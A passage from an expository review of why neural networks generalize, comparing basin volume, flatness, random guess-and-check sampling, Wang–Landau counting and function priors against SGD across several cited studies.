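where V₁ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The good basins were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than the bad ones. In a network with 270,000 weights, the size of the ResNet-18 they describe for another task, a basin about 9 percent wider in every direction would be enough to produce this gap.

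A random search would therefore almost never land in one of these bad basins. But the experiment doesn't compare all the bad solutions with all the good ones, and there may be far more bad basins than good ones. The poisoned networks also had to fit more images, which could itself make their solutions sharper.

Huang, Emam and colleagues also trained a VGG network with 13 optimizers, two of which did not use ordinary gradient steps. All the trained networks generalized far better than a linear model with about as many weights as the ResNet-18. This suggests that good generalization does not depend on a particular optimizer, although performance differed between optimizers.

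### What the volume estimates measure

Monte Carlo estimates average r^N over a random sample of directions instead of all of them, where r is the basin's radius in a given direction and N is the number of weights. They are unreliable when N is large because r^N depends so strongly on r. In a network with 10,000 weights, a direction in which the basin extends 1 percent further contributes about 10⁴³ times as much to the average. The longest sampled radius determines the result, so the estimate tends to grow as researchers sample more directions.

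Random directions also miss much of the volume. Suppose a minimum has 500 curvatures of 1 and 500 of 0.0001. Its basin is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as large as one in which all 1,000 curvatures are 1. But the curvature in a random direction is usually close to the average, 0.5, and estimating the volume from the radius in that direction gives a factor of only about 10¹⁵⁰. In this example, the method measures something closer to the Hessian trace than to the true volume.

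The method also counts only points that a straight line from the minimum can reach without leaving the basin, so it misses most of a curved valley, whose full volume may be infinite. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, calculated this straight-line volume for the two-weight network and found that it is the same at every minimum, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). But rescaling does change this volume when two layers have different numbers of weights.

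Scherlis and Belrose developed a version that weights each region by its probability at initialization, which keeps the total finite. Fan and colleagues defend the simpler method by arguing that the differences between basins are often much larger than the errors. They found the same trends with 50 random directions as with 500.

### Guess-and-check

The guess-and-check procedure draws all the weights from a fixed distribution, checks whether the network fits the training data, and repeats until one does. Over many runs, the proportion of accepted networks that generalize well estimates how much of the weight-space volume that fits the training data also generalizes well. This avoids having to estimate the volume of individual basins.

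The number of random guesses needed to fit the training data rises exponentially with the number of examples. A random rule for two classes fits n labels with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so fitting 32 images takes about four billion guesses on average. With ten classes, fitting 30 images would take about 10³⁰. Real networks can be more or less likely to fit than a random rule, but experiments with this method are still limited to tiny datasets.

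In the two-weight network, random sampling matches gradient descent on generalization but not on sharpness, so generalization and flatness need separate tests. The sampler draws both weights uniformly between −10 and 10 and accepts the network if its output is very close to 1. Sharper parts of the valley are narrower but also longer, and the two effects cancel. For positive weights, the part of the valley with w₁ between 1 and 2 therefore has the same area as the part with w₁ between 5 and 10. Half the accepted networks have a sharpness above 10.1, and about 35 percent are too sharp for gradient descent to settle at them with a learning rate of 0.1. All the accepted networks compute nearly the same function, so they generalize equally well.

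Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, used guess-and-check to argue that generalization does not require gradient descent. They also tested Pattern Search, which changes the weights without computing gradients. With few training examples, both methods reached test accuracies comparable to SGD's.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result largely to a poor starting point for SGD. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every starting weight between −1 and 1. These large weights produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradients become tiny as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly. SGD then almost stops while some images are still close to the boundary between the classes. Guess-and-check avoids this problem because multiplying a ReLU layer by a positive number leaves the predicted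 class unchanged.

Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, to distinguish 0 from 7 using 16 MNIST images. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6 percent on test images and guess-and-check 82.8 percent. With standard initialization, SGD reached 96.3 percent while guess-and-check barely changed. When they started SGD from networks found by guess-and-check, test accuracy improved in almost every case. The solutions SGD tends to reach must therefore fill only a small part of the volume of weights that fit the training data on this task.

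They then varied the width and depth of LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet, using pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. SGD generalized better in wider networks, but width mostly didn't change how well guess-and-check generalized or how likely it was to fit the data. They therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD.

Greater depth made guess-and-check perform worse, and SGD performed the same or worse. Deeper networks were also less likely to fit the data by chance. Because the two methods responded similarly, Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture. They could use at most 32 training images, and they stress that depth may help with more data.

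Chiang and colleagues reported that width also helps guess-and-check, but they compared networks with similar loss after dividing the outputs by the size of the weights. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of how quickly the output changes with the input, the trend reversed. Average test accuracy does not depend on what the outputs are divided by, so it is the better basis for comparison. Peleg and Hein's results show that SGD is biased toward better solutions, but not whether those solutions are flatter, because they did not measure sharpness.

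### A case where width hurts and depth helps

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that width and depth can have opposite effects on random sampling. The task is to recover a low-rank matrix from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. The model is a product of weight matrices, sometimes with an activation function between them.

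In a very wide model with random weights, the entries of the product behave like independent Gaussian numbers. Fitting 15 measurements of a 5 × 5 matrix, for example, leaves ten independent combinations of entries undetermined, and in the wide limit the measurements carry no information about those ten. Guess-and-check then does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. This holds for linear, tanh and other activations with σ(−z) = −σ(z). Gradient descent from small random weights provably recovers the matrix in a two-layer linear version, so the optimizer is necessary in this case.

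Depth has the opposite effect because a product of many random square matrices stretches one direction far more than the others. After rescaling to a fixed size, the product is close to rank one. A 5 × 5 matrix of rank one has only nine degrees of freedom, so 15 suitable measurements can determine it. Alexander and colleagues prove that the probability of a poor solution falls at least as fast as 1/depth.

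Their experiments with 15 measurements of a 5 × 5 matrix agree with both results, even for networks with Leaky ReLU, which the theorems do not cover. The theorem about depth assumes linear layers and a rank-one target, so the bias toward rank one that depth creates matches the target. This may explain the conflict with Peleg and Hein, who tested image classifiers, where there is no reason to expect this bias to help.

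### Why large networks contain many copies of small ones

For ReLU networks, Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a positive result about random sampling. They assume that a small network of width w and depth d can explain the data. They then sample uniformly from all the weights, within fixed bounds, with which a larger network of width W and depth D fits the training set. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the probability of a wrong output on a new input is at most about

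wdWD/n,

where n is the number of training examples.

The proof builds a copy of the small network inside the large one. It gives each extra unit a strongly negative bias and small incoming weights from the copy, so the unit stays off and its outgoing weights can take any value. If a network of width 10 is copied into one of width 1,000, only about 10,000 of the million weights between two hidden layers are restricted. The other 99 percent are free, so the small network corresponds to a huge volume of the large network's parameter space.

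These free weights are flat directions that exist without an optimizer, which makes this the clearest link between architectural redundancy and generalization. Earlier proofs mostly restricted the weights to a discrete set, where an exact copy of the small network has positive probability. With continuous weights, a copy contributes volume only if the small network still works after slight changes to its weights. The volume grows with the size of the changes it tolerates, so the proof depends directly on a form of flatness. But the theorem does not give the sharpness of a typical sampled network.

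The bound also gets worse as W and D grow, though by less than the number of weights would suggest, so it does not show that extra size helps. It is also weak when some labels are wrong. If a constant fraction ε of the labels are corrupted, the guaranteed error is of order Wε, which exceeds 1 for a network of width 100 once more than 1 percent of the labels are wrong.

### Counting solutions by their test accuracy

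Pakman and colleagues estimated how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy, which let them use larger datasets than the tiny ones used with guess-and-check. They studied networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either 1 or −1, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images.

Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, takes a random walk through the possible networks by flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps an estimate g of the number of networks at each combination of accuracies, and accepts a move with probability

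min(1, g_current/g_proposed).

The algorithm therefore always accepts moves toward rare combinations and often rejects moves toward common ones. After each step, it multiplies g for the current combination by a factor that starts at about 2.7, which makes it less likely to return there. Each time it has visited all the combinations about equally often, it moves this factor closer to 1. The final values of g show which test accuracy is most common among networks that fit the training data perfectly.

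The table shows how many percentage points higher SGD's test accuracy was than this most common value. The deeper network has an extra convolutional layer, and the wider one has twice as many hidden units.

| Dataset | Network | 30 training images | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | base | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST | deeper | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST | wider | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | base | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
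| Fashion-MNIST | deeper | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | wider | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

SGD's advantage shrank greatly between 30 and 300 images, but it grew slightly between 300 and 600 in three of the six cases. The decline was more regular under full-batch training, with one exception. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data is scarce and that the architecture matters more as data grows.

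The size of the decline depends on the measure used. On MNIST, random sampling made 1.6 to 1.7 times as many test errors as full-batch training with 30 images, and 1.9 to 2.2 times as many with 600. By this ratio, the optimizer became more important on MNIST but less important on Fashion-MNIST. Even 600 images is a small dataset, and some runs took more than 600 hours.

Results with more data or other sampling methods are more favorable to the volume hypothesis. According to Pakman and colleagues, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that in many models the most common solutions generalized about as well as those found by carefully tuned SGD, or better. In one example this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, used the Wang–Landau method on points arranged in spirals and found that the most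 common solutions had very high test accuracy, which increased with network depth.

*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) found another advantage of high-volume solutions on modular arithmetic. After memorizing new, noisy data, networks sampled from large regions kept about 95 percent test accuracy on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW fell to about 75 percent.

Pakman and colleagues' experiments cannot test flatness in the usual sense, because the network's weights can only be 1 or −1, so they cannot change by small amounts and the loss has no Hessian.

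### More data, smaller basins

Fan and colleagues measured basin volume directly and found that it can fall as generalization improves. They trained networks on different amounts of data, then compared all the solutions using the loss on the smallest training set. They usually placed the edge of a basin where this loss reached 0.1.

On MNIST, networks trained on 60 images had larger basins than networks trained on all 60,000 when both were measured on the same 60 images. But their test accuracy was only 67.5 percent, compared with 97.7 percent for the networks trained on the full dataset. The better solutions therefore exist in the small dataset's loss landscape, but their basins are tiny, and training on 60 images never reaches them. CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern.

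The largest measured radius of the basin that training found scaled roughly as the number of training images to the power −0.18, so ten times as much data shortened it by about a third. In a network with 235,000 weights, this corresponds to a drop in volume of about 43,000 orders of magnitude. Defining the basin's edge by a loss of 0.01 changed the exponent to −0.26, so the exponent is not a fixed property of the network.

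Gradient descent still found relatively large basins in most of these landscapes. When Fan and colleagues added mislabelled images, enlarging the dataset by even about 3 percent was usually enough to shrink the basins noticeably. Adding correctly labelled images also shrank the basins, but by less. Fan and colleagues propose that most small basins generalize badly and a few generalize very well, and that more data removes the large basins that compete with those few.

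With the dataset fixed, larger basins did tend to generalize better. SAM and smaller batches both increased basin volume and test accuracy. Whether flatness appears to help therefore depends on what the experimenter changes, as it did in the comparison of learning rates and regularizers.

The preference for large basins had exceptions. In modular arithmetic and in a task with points arranged in a spiral, solutions trained on more data sometimes had larger basins than the solution training found. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small basins could together outweigh one large one, but they did not count the basins. In modular arithmetic, test accuracy rose long after the network had fitted the training data, a delay known as grokking, while basin volume fell steadily throughout.

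These results seem to conflict with Lanzillotta and Hofmann's finding that a network trained on more images had more free directions. The two measures can differ because distances in random directions depend mainly on average curvature, and a network can gain exactly flat directions while becoming steeper in the others.

### The prior probability of a function

Basin volume describes a single minimum, but the weights that compute one function can lie in many separate regions of weight space. In *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) therefore combine these regions in the prior P(f), the probability that a network with random starting weights computes the function f. They treat two classifiers as computing the same function if both give the same label to every training and test input.

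If one keeps only the functions that fit the training data, their relative probabilities under random sampling are still proportional to P(f). A known bound links this prior to generalization. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples, every function that fits them has an error of at most

(ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ))/m.

For example, with 500 training examples and δ = 0.05, a function with a prior of 10⁻⁵⁰ has an error of at most 24 percent. With a prior of 10⁻²⁰, the bound is 10 percent.

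Zhang and colleagues first sampled 100 million random networks that each map seven binary inputs to one output, and estimated each function's prior from how often it appeared. Among the functions that SGD found most often, those with a larger prior tended to have flatter minima. The function that always gives the same output had both the largest prior and the flattest minima.

They next trained networks on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding different numbers of mislabelled examples to the training set to obtain solutions of varying quality. With SGD, flatness correlated with test accuracy, though less tightly than log P(f) did. When they trained a fully connected network with Adam, or with Entropy-SGD, which explicitly favors flat regions, the correlation between flatness and test accuracy weakened or disappeared, while the correlation with log P(f) remained. Switching to Adam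 weakened the flatness correlation less for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 than for the fully connected network.

Zhang and colleagues also changed sharpness without changing the function or its prior by rescaling the layers. In one run, they multiplied one layer by 5.9 and divided the next by the same number, and sharpness jumped. The steep gradients then briefly pushed SGD to other functions, but it soon returned to nearly the original function, with much lower sharpness. Sharpness also fell when they kept training after the network had fitted the data, while the prior stayed constant.

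In these experiments, the prior predicts generalization better than flatness does, but it cannot explain how sharp a particular solution is. Every minimum of the two-weight network computes the same function and so has the same prior, whether its sharpness is 2 or 100. Zhang and colleagues also had to approximate the prior on image data by treating the networks as infinitely wide. Most of the variation in test accuracy came from mislabelled examples, so the correlation is weaker evidence about the smaller differences between ordinary training runs.

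In experiments by Mingard and colleagues (2021), SGD found functions with roughly the probabilities that random sampling would give. But Peleg and Hein found a gap of more than 13 percentage points in average accuracy between the two methods, so this agreement can be too rough to predict average accuracy. The probabilities of different functions under random sampling vary by many orders of magnitude, so SGD could be ten times as likely to find good functions and still seem to match random sampling on a logarithmic scale.
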